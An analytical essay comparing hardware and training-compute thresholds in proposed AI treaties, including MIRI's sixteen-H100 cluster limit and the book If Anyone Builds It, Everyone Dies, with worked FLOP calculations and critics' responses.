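Under *A Narrow Path*, anyone with about $3 million could buy a cluster that needs no licence and perform 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, more than the total Miotti wanted to ban outright in 2023. A cluster just below Aguirre's threshold could perform 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, about three times what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B. The owner would still have to register any run above 10^25 FLOP, but would be trusted to do so.

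The bigger gap is research, because people who look for better training methods run many small experiments and can often do this on modest hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) projects that, if trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will come from hardware with the speed of about 1,000 H100s. Aguirre's licensing threshold is almost the same, so about half of the new methods would come from clusters below it. Each of them could make the training limit less effective. A reader responding to the announcement of *A Narrow Path* said the plan's primary weakness was that monitoring large data centres does not easily block progress in algorithms.

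ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, tries to cover some of this with a separate ban on AIs that improve other AIs. Another reader thought the ban would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that it applies only to systems that developers find through mathematical optimization, so it leaves most ordinary software alone. A different reader asked whether that definition still included nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, and it appears to. The ban would also not cover a human researcher who improves training methods by hand, and regulators would have little chance of noticing violations in clusters they do not monitor.

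The higher thresholds do not make hidden clusters easy to find either. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to start missing even undisguised facilities below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and both licensing thresholds are below that size. According to them, *A Narrow Path* is the only one of the three proposals that includes methods of searching for undeclared sites, using satellites, aircraft and electricity records. The other two focus on tracking chips through the supply chain, which does little to find chips that disappeared before the tracking began.

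Aguirre, Miotti, and Al Ramiah and colleagues accepted these gaps for different reasons. Aguirre wants companies to keep innovating and profiting below the caps, and would deal with smaller systems through liability law and safety rules that get stricter as the risk rises. Developers of the most dangerous combinations would be strictly liable for harm, while those who build weaker or narrower tools would get legal protection. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a clear and consistent trigger, and they trust the expert panel to correct its level. Miotti wrote into the 2023 treaty that its thresholds were imperfect proxies and that dangerous AI would need less computation over time. The treaty also leaves states free to regulate below its thresholds.

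Lowering a limit later is a reasonable plan for training runs, because the new limit can apply to every run that starts after it. It works less well for hardware, because the clusters already exist. If an agency cut Aguirre's threshold from 1,010 H100s to 101, it would need to know about every cluster in between, and the owners would have bought those chips legally without telling anyone. Some would declare them, but those with something to hide might not. An agency that expects to lower its threshold should therefore record all new chips from the first day, including those in clusters too small to need a licence.

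## The eight-chip limit in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

An agency that starts with a very low threshold has less need to lower it later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, propose such a threshold in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. They argue that any superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill everyone, so governments have to use a treaty to prevent anyone from building one. Under the treaty, countries would move all the computing power that could train or run more powerful new AIs to places where observers from several member states can monitor it.

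Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a threshold of eight of the most advanced graphics processing units (GPUs) from 2024. The H100 is a GPU, although most GPUs are made for gaming. Under their rule, it would be "illegal to have nine GPUs that powerful in your garage, unmonitored".

### The reason for a low number

Yudkowsky and Soares want a clearly safe threshold because nobody knows how much computing it takes to create a dangerous AI. Most other drafters instead work back from a training limit. Yudkowsky and Soares call a low threshold "the safest bet" and introduce the eight-chip figure with "say", so it is an example rather than a calculated limit.

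The argument for an eight-chip limit depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the threshold is too low, some owners of harmless hardware have to accept inspections. If it is too high, everyone may die, in Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Someone who accepts that comparison should prefer a low number, but the argument would support four chips or twenty about as well as eight. It is also much less persuasive to readers who think a dangerous AI would give some warning first.

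The run-time formula gives a rough idea of how safe eight chips are. At 50% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, eight H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. They would need eight years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's ban begins, and 32 years to match the compute used to train DeepSeek's R1. Training methods would have to become about thirty times more efficient for eight chips to produce a model like R1 in a year, and R1 is far from a superintelligence. So "clearly safe" seems a fair description of eight chips used to train a model from scratch with the methods of 2025.

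The eight-chip limit is less clearly right for someone who improves a published model. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears on the book's website, forbids using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Eight unmonitored H100s could reach that total in under ten months.

### One server, about $250,000

NVIDIA's best established chip in 2024 was the H200, which the think tank IFP describes as an upgraded H100 released in March of that year. The upgrade added memory but no computing speed, so eight H200s still count as eight H100-equivalents. NVIDIA's standard server for these chips holds eight, so the book's limit is equivalent to one server. At MIRI's 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the chips would cost about $250,000, not including the rest of the server. The eight chips together draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, more than an ordinary household socket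 can supply, so few people will reach the limit at home unintentionally.

The limit doesn't match a single server of newer chips. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, reports that servers for NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, also hold eight chips. Each chip is more than twice as fast as an H100, and a full server is equal to about eighteen H100s. A university department that bought one Blackwell server would be well over the book's limit if the limit refers to computing power rather than the number of chips, as the book's phrase "at the level of" eight GPUs suggests.

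### How the number became controversial

Two press reviews criticized the limit. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), pointed out that the largest training runs used tens of thousands of GPUs. She called the monitoring proposals draconian and wrote that mainstream AI safety organizations thought they were impossible to implement and would ruin the global economy if implemented. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, listed the limit among several measures that it called "astoundingly casual authoritarianism", including making AI research a crime and destroying rogue data centres with airstrikes.

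The eight-chip limit seems unlikely to ruin the economy by itself. Large companies own nearly all the computing power that matters economically, and they would be above any of the proposed thresholds. The ban on more powerful AIs would hurt them, but it would cost them about the same if the threshold were 1,000 chips. The lower threshold would also burden small owners and make the inspectors' job much harder. Collier's doubt about implementation is therefore a more serious objection to the threshold than the economic one.

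Collier also argues that the chip proposals follow from a very specific set of beliefs, including that a superintelligence will improve its own code until the amount of hardware it has hardly matters. That belief would favour a low limit, but a low limit can be justified without it. If human researchers gradually find training methods that need less computation, the dangerous amount of hardware will also shrink, only more slowly. If hardware didn't matter at all, even before such an AI existed, there would be little point in counting chips.

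In a review posted on X, the philosopher William MacAskill objected to the book's broader demand that it become illegal for AI companies to "charge ahead" as they have been doing, though he is often counted among the critics of the eight-chip limit itself. He thought this was extremely unlikely to happen, that it distracted from more practical measures, and that stopping the leaders could do harm by giving others time to catch up. In *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI took MacAskill to oppose government monitoring of computing in general.

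The eight-chip limit came up in the discussion under Bensinger's post. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought MacAskill had expressed himself badly and suggested he had meant to reject a global ban on advanced AI that relied on "relatively crude tools like banning anyone from having more than 8 GPUs". MacAskill later commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, conceding that he had worded his sentence on computing poorly, "in ways Habryka clarified". He said he was not against monitoring, since it was good for society to have more options, but he didn't say how large a cluster should be before monitoring begins.

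Bensinger and MacAskill therefore disagree less about thresholds than the tone of their exchange suggests. Bensinger had argued that even people who doubt the need for a halt should want monitoring now, because it keeps a later halt possible, and MacAskill's comment comes close to accepting this. MacAskill's worry about others catching up also supports a low threshold, provided that nearly all countries join, because a limit of eight chips would cover the smaller developers who could catch up unobserved under a limit of 100,000.

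MacAskill's remaining objection is mostly political. He mentioned someone who could have doubled philanthropic funding for AI safety but confused the whole field with the demand to stop AI. That person found the demand so foolish that the conversation failed. MacAskill blamed an earlier magazine article by Yudkowsky for this. The anecdote is a single case and concerns stopping AI rather than counting chips, but a limit as striking as eight chips could easily have the same effect.

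Sympathetic readers also had doubts about the number. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, admitted in his *Book Review* that his first reaction was to call the limit insane. He then wrote: "Seems low. But now we'd be talking price." He meant that once people accept that some amount of hardware needs monitoring, they can negotiate over how much. He doesn't currently support the treaty himself, but he wants governments to build the ability to agree on one. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he replied to Collier and MacAskill that writers who believe an extreme measure is necessary should say so.

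### Monitoring or a ban

One participant in the LessWrong discussion called Habryka's wording a straw man, arguing that eight GPUs is only a possible threshold for international monitoring of what the owner does with them. This is a fair correction to the wording, though Habryka was only guessing at what MacAskill had meant. Collier and Reason both wrote that the limit applies to GPUs without monitoring or oversight, so the correction doesn't apply to them.

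The rule is stricter than the word "monitoring" suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares want the hardware gathered in places that observers can reach, so a person with nine such chips probably could not keep them at home for inspectors to visit. Under the treaty draft, the new international agency could also require a country to move its chips into fewer declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips but could not choose where to put them and would lose much of their control over how to use them.

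The draft allows only member states to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and it denies other states access to them. For countries outside the treaty, the rule would amount to a ban on ownership, and a company there could not make its second server legal by inviting inspectors.

### Where gaming cards fit in

The same defender pointed out that people who hear "eight GPUs" tend to think of consumer hardware, and quoted the book's online appendix, which says AI chips are so specialized that tracking them would have few side effects. According to the appendix, an H100 needs the cooling and power of a data centre and is "typically tens to thousands of times" better at AI work than standard computers with consumer CPUs.

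Another commenter objected that this was the wrong comparison, because the rule would first affect people with powerful consumer GPUs, and an H100 is not thousands of times better than those. A MIRI researcher who had helped to write the appendix largely agreed, estimating that the gap between an H100 and a top consumer GPU "probably isn't even 10x" and that desktop GPUs sold for AI work are often within a factor of three of data-centre chips. The researcher expected the treaty to control those desktop GPUs, but still defended the comparison with ordinary computers as a measure of what the treaty would cost, arguing that banning the best consumer GPUs would be "not so bad", while banning laptops would be very costly or impossible.

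If these estimates are right, matching the speed of eight H100s takes at most 80 top gaming cards, or 24 of the desktop AI models. Nine gaming cards in a garage would equal only three H100s even if each card were a third as fast as an H100, so the limit would not catch ordinary gamers. But it could catch an animation studio or a gaming café with a hundred top cards, though neither has much to do with AI.

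A drafter could exempt gaming cards, but then anyone could build the equivalent of a forbidden cluster from parts sold in shops. The cards' smaller memory would not prevent this. Another commenter in the same discussion gave the H100's memory as 80 gigabytes and that of the RTX 5090, a top gaming card, as 32, so eighty RTX 5090s would have four times as much memory in total as eight H100s. The owner would have to split a large model over many more cards, and the slower connections between them would waste some of the cards' speed. Gaming cards are therefore a poor choice for a company, but perhaps acceptable to somebody who wants to avoid inspectors.

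The book's supporters don't agree on whether the limit should cover consumer GPUs. Mowshowitz assumes it wouldn't. He says he doesn't know what to do about them in the long term, but expects that a determined effort would find an answer. The MIRI researcher leaves the definition of an AI chip to a future technical body and describes their own views on it as weak. The treaty draft covers chips designed primarily for AI and adds that hardware made for other purposes "may" count if people can effectively repurpose it, a description that top gaming cards clearly fit. The claim that the limit concerns only specialized chips therefore depends on how a future technical body defines an AI chip. With a threshold this low, that definition will determine whether the limit affects a few thousand laboratories and companies or many other businesses too.

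### From eight to sixteen

The treaty on the book's website sets its threshold at sixteen H100-equivalents, the same as in MIRI's longer draft agreement. According to a footnote to the definitions in *Article II*, this is twice the book's "clearly-safe limit" but "likely still safe for some time yet". This confirms that the book's limit of eight GPUs refers to H100-class chips, since half of sixteen H100-equivalents is eight.

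This explains why the drafters consider the higher number tolerable, but not why they wanted it. It also departs from the book's argument that, when nobody knows where the danger begins, the line should be set where it is clearly safe. "Likely still safe for some time" is a weaker standard. One plausible motive is to spare more small owners, since the draft notes elsewhere that individuals rarely own sixteen H100s. Its introduction also warns readers to treat all its numerical thresholds as guesses.

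The change allows an owner to keep two H100 servers without inspection instead of one, and it cuts the time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP from eight years to four. The footnote relies on the agency to adjust the limit as circumstances change. In an emergency, the Director-General could lower it immediately for thirty days, after which the lower limit would need an executive council's approval. But if the limit returned to eight, the agency would have to find clusters of nine to sixteen H100s that owners had not been required to declare.

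## The sixteen-chip limit in MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's longer draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, also sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. Most of the other proposals name a hardware figure with little argument for it, but the MIRI team ties its figure to a set of training limits and explains why it isn't higher or lower. The team later added a memory limit to the definition. The conference version, published in July 2026, keeps the figure of 16 H100-equivalents.

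In the August talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described an earlier treaty text that set the limit at eight H100-equivalents, or roughly $200,000 to $300,000 of hardware. Scher said this was work in progress and might change, and the published versions set the limit at sixteen.

### The training limits it serves

The draft requires monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP and bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, meaning any further training of a model after the first, general round. All new training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so nobody could train a 2025 model with another 10^24 FLOP.

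The post-training limit is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, because many strong models are already in circulation. The drafters count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. Developers have released the weights of many of them, and a government cannot take back a file that thousands of people have copied. The drafters hope the lower limit will prevent large improvements to those models.

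MIRI describes the 10^24 FLOP limit as a gamble. Governments that adopted it would be betting that nobody can build superintelligence with that much computation, using the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. A training run of that size costs about a million dollars, so the ban would affect many more organizations than the few leading AI companies. The 10^22 FLOP threshold rests on more modest judgements, that models trained at that scale have seemed harmless so far and that hobbyists are unlikely to do so much computing by accident.

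The draft agreement counts either total operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one, although it is less work for the chip, and a 32-bit operation presumably counts as two. This avoids the mistake in Miotti's 2023 treaty, which counted only 32-bit operations.

### What counts as a covered chip cluster

The draft requires each country to bring its "covered chip clusters" into declared facilities, where monitors can check how the owners use them. The term applies to any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more than 16 H100-equivalents of speed or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

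The speed of a cluster is the sum of its chips' official ratings, so an owner cannot argue that the machines run more slowly in practice. The draft gives two ratings for an H100: a 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. TPP, the measure used in American export controls, is the speed multiplied by the number of bits. Sixteen H100s together perform 15,824 trillion operations per second and have a TPP of 253,184. One chip's TPP matches the speed of sixteen chips only because the number of bits is also sixteen, and an official could mistake that TPP for the limit on a whole cluster.

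The treaty text written for the book had only the speed test. The drafters added the memory test because linked smaller sites could otherwise exceed the training limits, but they did not update the rest of the agreement to match. Article V, which contains the duty to declare, still paraphrases the definition as a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents, a unit of speed. A country could cite that paraphrase to justify keeping a slow cluster with a lot of memory out of the register. The notes also still describe memory as less important than speed.

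To decide whether separate machines form one networked cluster, the drafters use three tests:

- The chips are physically in the same place.
- The connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).
- The owner has networked the machines to perform workloads together.

Hardware is covered if it meets any one of these conditions. Under the 2023 American order, an owner could avoid the rule by failing just one condition. The MIRI version is much harder to avoid, but it also covers hardware that nobody would normally call a cluster.

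Location is the easiest test for an inspector, who can count the chips in a building without tracing any cables. It also covers chips that the owner has not connected but could connect after the visit. One of the drafters' examples is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. In a university, those might belong to three research groups that have never shared any work. The draft places the duty to declare on the country, so it doesn't need to specify which group is responsible, but a national law would.

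The bandwidth test covers machines in different buildings. The drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so people with powerful home computers would not form a cluster just by being online. Data-centre equipment is much faster. For example, NVIDIA lists a networking bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second for its HGX B300, an eight-chip server, which is about 500 times the limit. The exact limit therefore hardly matters for pairs of machines, but it matters more for large groups because the drafters add up all the connections. A company with thirty offices on ordinary 1 Gbit/s lines could exceed 25 Gbit/s in total, and would have a covered cluster if its chips also exceeded one of the size limits.

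The workload test covers machines that work together over slower connections. Unlike the other two tests, it depends on how the owner uses the machines, so an inspector has to know something about that use to tell whether they form a cluster. The test will probably be most useful once investigators have found a shared project and need legal grounds to act on it.

The wording needs fixing in two places. "Any set of AI chips" doesn't require the chips to be in the same place, so read literally it would cover seventeen H100s in seventeen cities. This is clearly unintended, because the draft lets smaller groups of chips stay where they are. The wording also leaves the status of exactly 16 H100-equivalents unclear, because a covered cluster has more than 16, while Article V lets chips stay outside declared facilities if they total less than 16. This is one of the most common cluster sizes, since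 two standard H100 servers hold exactly 16 chips.

The limit applies to each cluster separately, and the draft does not limit how many small clusters a country may have. A thousand laboratories with fifteen H100s each would hold 15,000 undeclared chips. By contrast, the 1991 START I treaty, which the drafters cite as a precedent, capped each side's total at 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads. To keep small holdings from growing, the MIRI draft forbids owners to combine them or to rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring. Under the draft, governments would also make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales. The drafters decided against a register of every loose chip because they expect few to be unaccounted for once countries have declared the clusters.

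### A week and two years

The drafters calculate how long the largest undeclared cluster would need to reach their training limits. They assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. NVIDIA (2023) gives the H100's 8-bit speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second, but that figure includes the sparsity shortcut. Without it, the speed is half as high, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page explains for users of its own cluster. This leaves 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip:

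10^22 FLOP / (16 × 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.5) = 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times larger and takes 731 days, or two years. In 16-bit arithmetic all the times double.

| Limit in the draft | 16 H100s, 8-bit | 16 H100s, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, monitoring begins | 7.3 days | 14.6 days |
| 10^23 FLOP, post-training ban | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10^24 FLOP, general ban | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |

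The explanation of the cluster limit mentions only the one-week and two-year figures. It omits the middle row, which shows that the owner of a cluster too small to require declaration could break the post-training ban in under eleven weeks. Lowering the cluster limit would not solve this problem, because making 10^23 FLOP take two years would require a limit of 1.6 H100s.

The two years are also a shorter margin than the low chip count suggests. Measured in 16-bit arithmetic, MIRI's cluster limit leaves four years before its training ban, while *A Narrow Path* leaves 6.3 years between its licensing thresholds for hardware and for training runs, even though it allows about six times as many chips. MIRI sets both limits lower, but its ban begins at only 10^24 FLOP, so a cheater would reach the forbidden total sooner.

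### Testing the reasons for sixteen

MIRI's first argument for sixteen chips is that the number fits these training limits. It accepts that people could reach 10^22 FLOP on undeclared chips but considers 10^24 FLOP somewhat impractical, adding that a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected. This is a fair argument as far as the general ban is concerned. A group with sixteen H100s would also have little reason to spend two years training a model from scratch when it could download gpt-oss-120B, which took five times as much computation. The group would be more tempted by better training methods or by improving the downloaded model, and the sixteen-chip limit offers much less protection against either.

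The cluster limit does almost nothing to help enforce the monitoring limit of 10^22 FLOP, because an undeclared cluster could complete a run of that size every week. Monitors would see only the runs in declared facilities and any that honest owners report from elsewhere. That may be enough to follow the general state of the field, which is one purpose of the monitoring limit, but it would not reveal a secret project.

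The drafters also argue that training on sixteen chips for any realistic length of time probably poses minimal risk, because models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have appeared innocuous. But sixteen H100s can perform 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so the evidence concerns models trained with a fiftieth of the compute the cluster could supply in that time. MIRI makes a similar mistake when it describes a second gamble, that secretly improved algorithms would still not be enough to build superintelligence with 10^22 FLOP. Someone who has already broken the research ban is unlikely to stop training after a week just because continuing would require approval. It would be more accurate to state the gamble in terms of 5 × 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP.

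Another weakness of the low-risk argument is that it considers only training, although the same sixteen chips can also run models that others have trained. In August 2025, the drafters thought that existing AIs did not obviously seem capable of doing research that would greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. They wrote that once such an AI exists, an agreement must also control the running of models, which would be more invasive. Developers have since released considerably stronger models. If the drafters' judgement no longer holds, a limit derived from training times addresses only part of the risk.

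MIRI's case that the limit spares hobbyists is stronger. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI notes that nobody will exceed the limit by owning a few old games consoles. But according to a footnote in MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the agreement, sixteen H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Such a laboratory would have to declare its hardware as soon as it expanded.

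The same summary puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. As in the dispute over the book's limit, that ratio fits top gaming cards but not ordinary computers. Offices would therefore stay under the limit, but a gaming café or an animation studio could need monitoring. According to the notes to the draft, no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and a cluster above the limit needs monitoring if its owner could configure it to train or run AI.

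The remaining reason for the limit is enforcement. The drafters expect smaller clusters to be harder to find, and they chose sixteen partly because lower limits would be increasingly infeasible. This explains why they did not choose four, but it also counts against sixteen. MIRI concedes that a cluster of sixteen H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable" and that it did not give the difficulty of monitoring much weight. One reader of MIRI's explanation thought this difficulty should have been central. The reader argued that nobody could enforce a ban if somebody could build superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100, and wanted a plan that does not depend on enforcing one.

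A limit can still be useful even if inspectors cannot find every violation. Scher hopes that most owners of hardware this expensive are companies, that companies mostly obey the law, and that employees will report some of those that don't. This seems plausible for a firm with forty chips and a legal department. It is much less reassuring if a government helps hide the chips. The drafters acknowledge that countries might undermine their own collection of the hardware.

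The draft's notes describe a phased alternative in which countries would declare their largest clusters first. They could declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and progressively smaller ones as inspectors get better at finding them. The notes acknowledge that this would give states more time to hide their smaller clusters. The main text instead gives each country 120 days to find and declare every cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents.

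### One new server is over the line

When the drafters chose sixteen H100-equivalents, an owner could picture the limit as two servers. For hardware on sale in 2026, it is less than one. NVIDIA lists two eight-chip servers of its Blackwell generation as shipping, the HGX B200 and the HGX B300. It rates both at 36 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity, where one petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s. Without sparsity that is 18 petaFLOP/s:

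18,000 trillion FLOP/s / 989 trillion FLOP/s = 18.2 H100-equivalents

Each of these servers therefore exceeds the speed limit. They also exceed the memory limit, since the B200 version has 1.4 terabytes and the B300 version has 2.1.

| Eight-chip server | 16-bit speed without sparsity | H100-equivalents | Accelerator memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7.9 petaFLOP/s | 8 | 640 GB |
| HGX B200 | 18 petaFLOP/s | 18.2 | 1,400 GB |
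| HGX B300 | 18 petaFLOP/s | 18.2 | 2,100 GB |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 (preliminary figures) | 32 petaFLOP/s | 32.4 | 2,300 GB |
| *Limit in the draft* | *15.8 petaFLOP/s* | *16* | *1,280 GB* |

NVIDIA's documents give different memory figures for the DGX B300, a complete system with the same eight chips. The product page lists 2.1 terabytes, while the user guide lists 2.3 (eight times 288 GB). Both figures are far above 1,280 GB, but a discrepancy of about 10% could decide whether a smaller cluster is over the limit. An agreement would therefore need an official list of ratings for each chip and could not rely on advertising material.

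The definition of an H100-equivalent causes a bigger problem with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The draft defines it as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a TPP of 15,824, which amount to the same thing for an H100. Rubin chips, however, are relatively faster in 8-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA expects an eight-chip Rubin server to reach 140 petaFLOP/s in that format without sparsity. Multiplied by eight bits, that gives a TPP of 1.12 million, or about 71 H100-equivalents, compared with 32 by the 16-bit measure. The server exceeds the sixteen-chip limit either way, but two Rubin chips exceed it only by the 8-bit TPP measure, which counts them as nearly 18 H100-equivalents instead of about 8. The draft seems to favour TPP, since it bases a cluster's capacity on the sum of its chips' TPP, but it does not specify which number format to use in the calculation.

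The memory limit affects older hardware too. An H200 is as fast as an H100 but has more memory, so sixteen H200s meet the speed limit exactly and exceed the memory limit. NVIDIA's data sheet covers three versions of the H100, and the one designed for ordinary expansion slots is only about three quarters as fast as the version in the draft's definition. By speed alone, an owner could keep twenty of those cards undeclared, but the memory limit allows only sixteen.

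The limit does not yet endanger private individuals, who are unlikely to buy a server like the DGX B300 by accident. According to NVIDIA, it weighs at least 123 kilograms and consumes 14.5 kilowatts. The change would affect small companies and university departments. Their first new server would put them over the limit, whereas in 2025 they could have bought two and stayed outside the system. If chips keep getting faster, smaller and smaller purchases will exceed the limit. On the TPP measure, one more doubling after Rubin would put a single chip over it.

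Raising the limit as hardware improves would defeat its purpose, because the computation needed to train a dangerous model does not increase when chips get faster. A fixed limit in H100-equivalents is the right choice for safety, but it will gradually come to cover individual machines rather than just clusters. The $500,000 figure reflects the 2025 market and is a poor guide to what a newly covered owner would have paid in 2026 or later.

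### The argument for 64 chips

A reader of MIRI's announcement thought that sixteen was too low. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the reader worked out how long an undeclared cluster would need for one, using a rounded 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilization:

5 × 10^26 FLOP / (16 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or 1,981 years

No ban would have to last nearly that long. The reader argued that an agreement could safely allow anything less effective than runs of this size, since they had not caused a catastrophe. The reader suggested that matching a leading model should take about fifty years. A cluster of 64 H100s would need 495 years with the methods of the time, or about fifty if those methods became ten times more efficient, so the reader proposed a limit of 64.

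MIRI replied that the two sides had started from different training limits. The reader wanted to keep undeclared clusters from matching the training compute of the largest models of 2025, while the draft is meant to keep them from reaching 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times less. MIRI also recommended using the chips' 8-bit speed, which would halve all of the reader's training times. On MIRI's assumptions, 64 H100s would reach the general ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP in six months. A limit of 64 chips is therefore reasonable for someone who regards the leading models of 2025 as a safe baseline, but much too high if the goal is to keep a margin below them.

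MIRI gives two reasons for wanting that margin in the explanation the reply cited. First, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Second, algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for a given capability. MIRI uses an estimate of a threefold reduction each year, and newer data suggested to MIRI that the decline was much faster. Another participant in the discussion also objected that the reader had allowed for only a tenfold gain from algorithmic progress, when the previous fifty years had brought more than that.

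If methods become three times more efficient each year, they become ten times more efficient in about two years and one month. MIRI imagined that its agreement would take effect one or two years after publication, by which time methods would have improved three- to ninefold. That would use up most of the reader's allowance for fifty years before the first inspection. If progress continued at that rate for about five years, a two-year run on 64 H100s could then match a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run from 2025.

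This answers the reader, but it does little to justify the number sixteen. By the same calculation, a cluster of sixteen H100s would reach that point in a little over six years. Quadrupling the limit would lose about fifteen months of protection, which are worth having, but neither limit would hold for long while methods keep improving. The drafters recognize this, writing that the size of cluster that needs monitoring would shrink threefold each year. A limit of sixteen chips would therefore have to fall to about five after one year and less than one after three, which is why they combine the limit with a ban on research into better training methods.

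The reader's allowance looks more sensible if the research ban works. If there is little or no progress after the agreement begins, a factor of ten could last for decades, and a limit of 64 chips would leave much more room for universities and small companies. The disagreement about chips is therefore partly about whether governments can stop research. MIRI's lower limit gives some protection if the ban is only partly effective, but going by the arithmetic, it would probably add only a year or so.

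A more basic objection is that the reader's argument treats the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence that models as capable as the existing ones are safe in anyone's hands. The companies that trained the existing models kept most of them on their own servers, with safeguards and some monitoring of users. The owner of a hidden cluster would have the weights and no such supervision. An argument for a higher limit would be more convincing if it were based on models whose weights are public, because anybody can already run those without supervision. In the cases MIRI cites, training such models took far less than 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a limit derived from them would be closer to the draft's.

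### A possible return to eight

MIRI calls the training limits its "current best guess", and the notes on the cluster definition allow for a reduction from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents, the figure in the book and in Scher's talk. The agreement's technical body would review the definition and propose changes, but the United States and China, the initial members of the Executive Council, could each veto them. An emergency reduction to 8 would therefore lapse after thirty days if either government opposed it.

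Halving the limit to eight H100-equivalents would double the time the largest undeclared cluster needs, to about fifteen days for 10^22 FLOP and four years for 10^24 in 8-bit arithmetic. If methods improved threefold a year, they would cancel out that delay in less than eight months. The change would make less difference for newer hardware than it seems, because a full Blackwell or Rubin server already exceeds sixteen H100-equivalents. However, a laboratory with four B200 chips, or about nine H100-equivalents, would come under the rule for the first time.

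## How low a threshold must go to catch AI research

If methods keep improving, any limit on training weakens each year, so drafters also want to know whether a cluster threshold can catch the research behind those improvements. That depends on how researchers use their chips.

### Training, experiments and agents

A research group can use AI chips to train a full model, to run experiments on better training methods, or to run AI agents. Agents are models that write code, start experiments and read the results with little human help.

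Training a full model takes the most hardware. A threshold of about 64 H100s is low enough to make a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP take at least a year if the run uses 16-bit arithmetic, or about 32 if it uses 8-bit. Experiments often need far less hardware, because a researcher can test an idea on a small model. The number of chips needed to run an agent depends mainly on memory, since the whole model normally has to fit on them. A model with a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each needs at least thirteen H100s, which have barely enough memory to hold it.

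A threshold can therefore be low enough to limit training but far too high to catch experiments. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is well below what a one-year training limit requires, but slightly too high to exclude a trillion-weight model. To catch most of the experiments that have improved language models so far, the threshold would have to be below three H100s.

### The hardware behind 36 innovations

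That last figure comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, a July 2025 study by Peter Barnett, who also worked on MIRI's draft agreement. Barnett listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and most general round of training. The list includes only methods used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they were based on.

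For each innovation, Barnett took the paper that introduced it, estimated the computation for every model its authors had trained, and added up the results. The total includes ablations, which are runs that leave out one component to see how much it contributes. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips and asked some of the researchers for missing figures.

The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, shows how little computing power AI research can require. In 2017, its inventors used one machine with eight NVIDIA P100 chips, together less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Their reported experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, which a single H100 at 50% utilization could repeat in under a day.

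Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so the researchers did not have to train a whole model to show that the result was unchanged. Some still needed many chips for a short time. One method for splitting training across processors took almost no total computation, but its developers tested it on hardware as fast as 485 H100s. A cluster threshold could catch research of this kind, which a limit on total FLOP would miss.

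Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half, and so would a cap on total computation at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. He concludes that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If eight H100s were instead the threshold for declaring a cluster, researchers could have made about half of the innovations without any monitoring.

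The study's appendix gives a hardware speed for 23 of the 36 innovations. The table shows how many of them each proposed threshold would have missed.

| Threshold | Proposal | Innovations at or below it, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | none | 6 |
| 8 H100s | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 13 |
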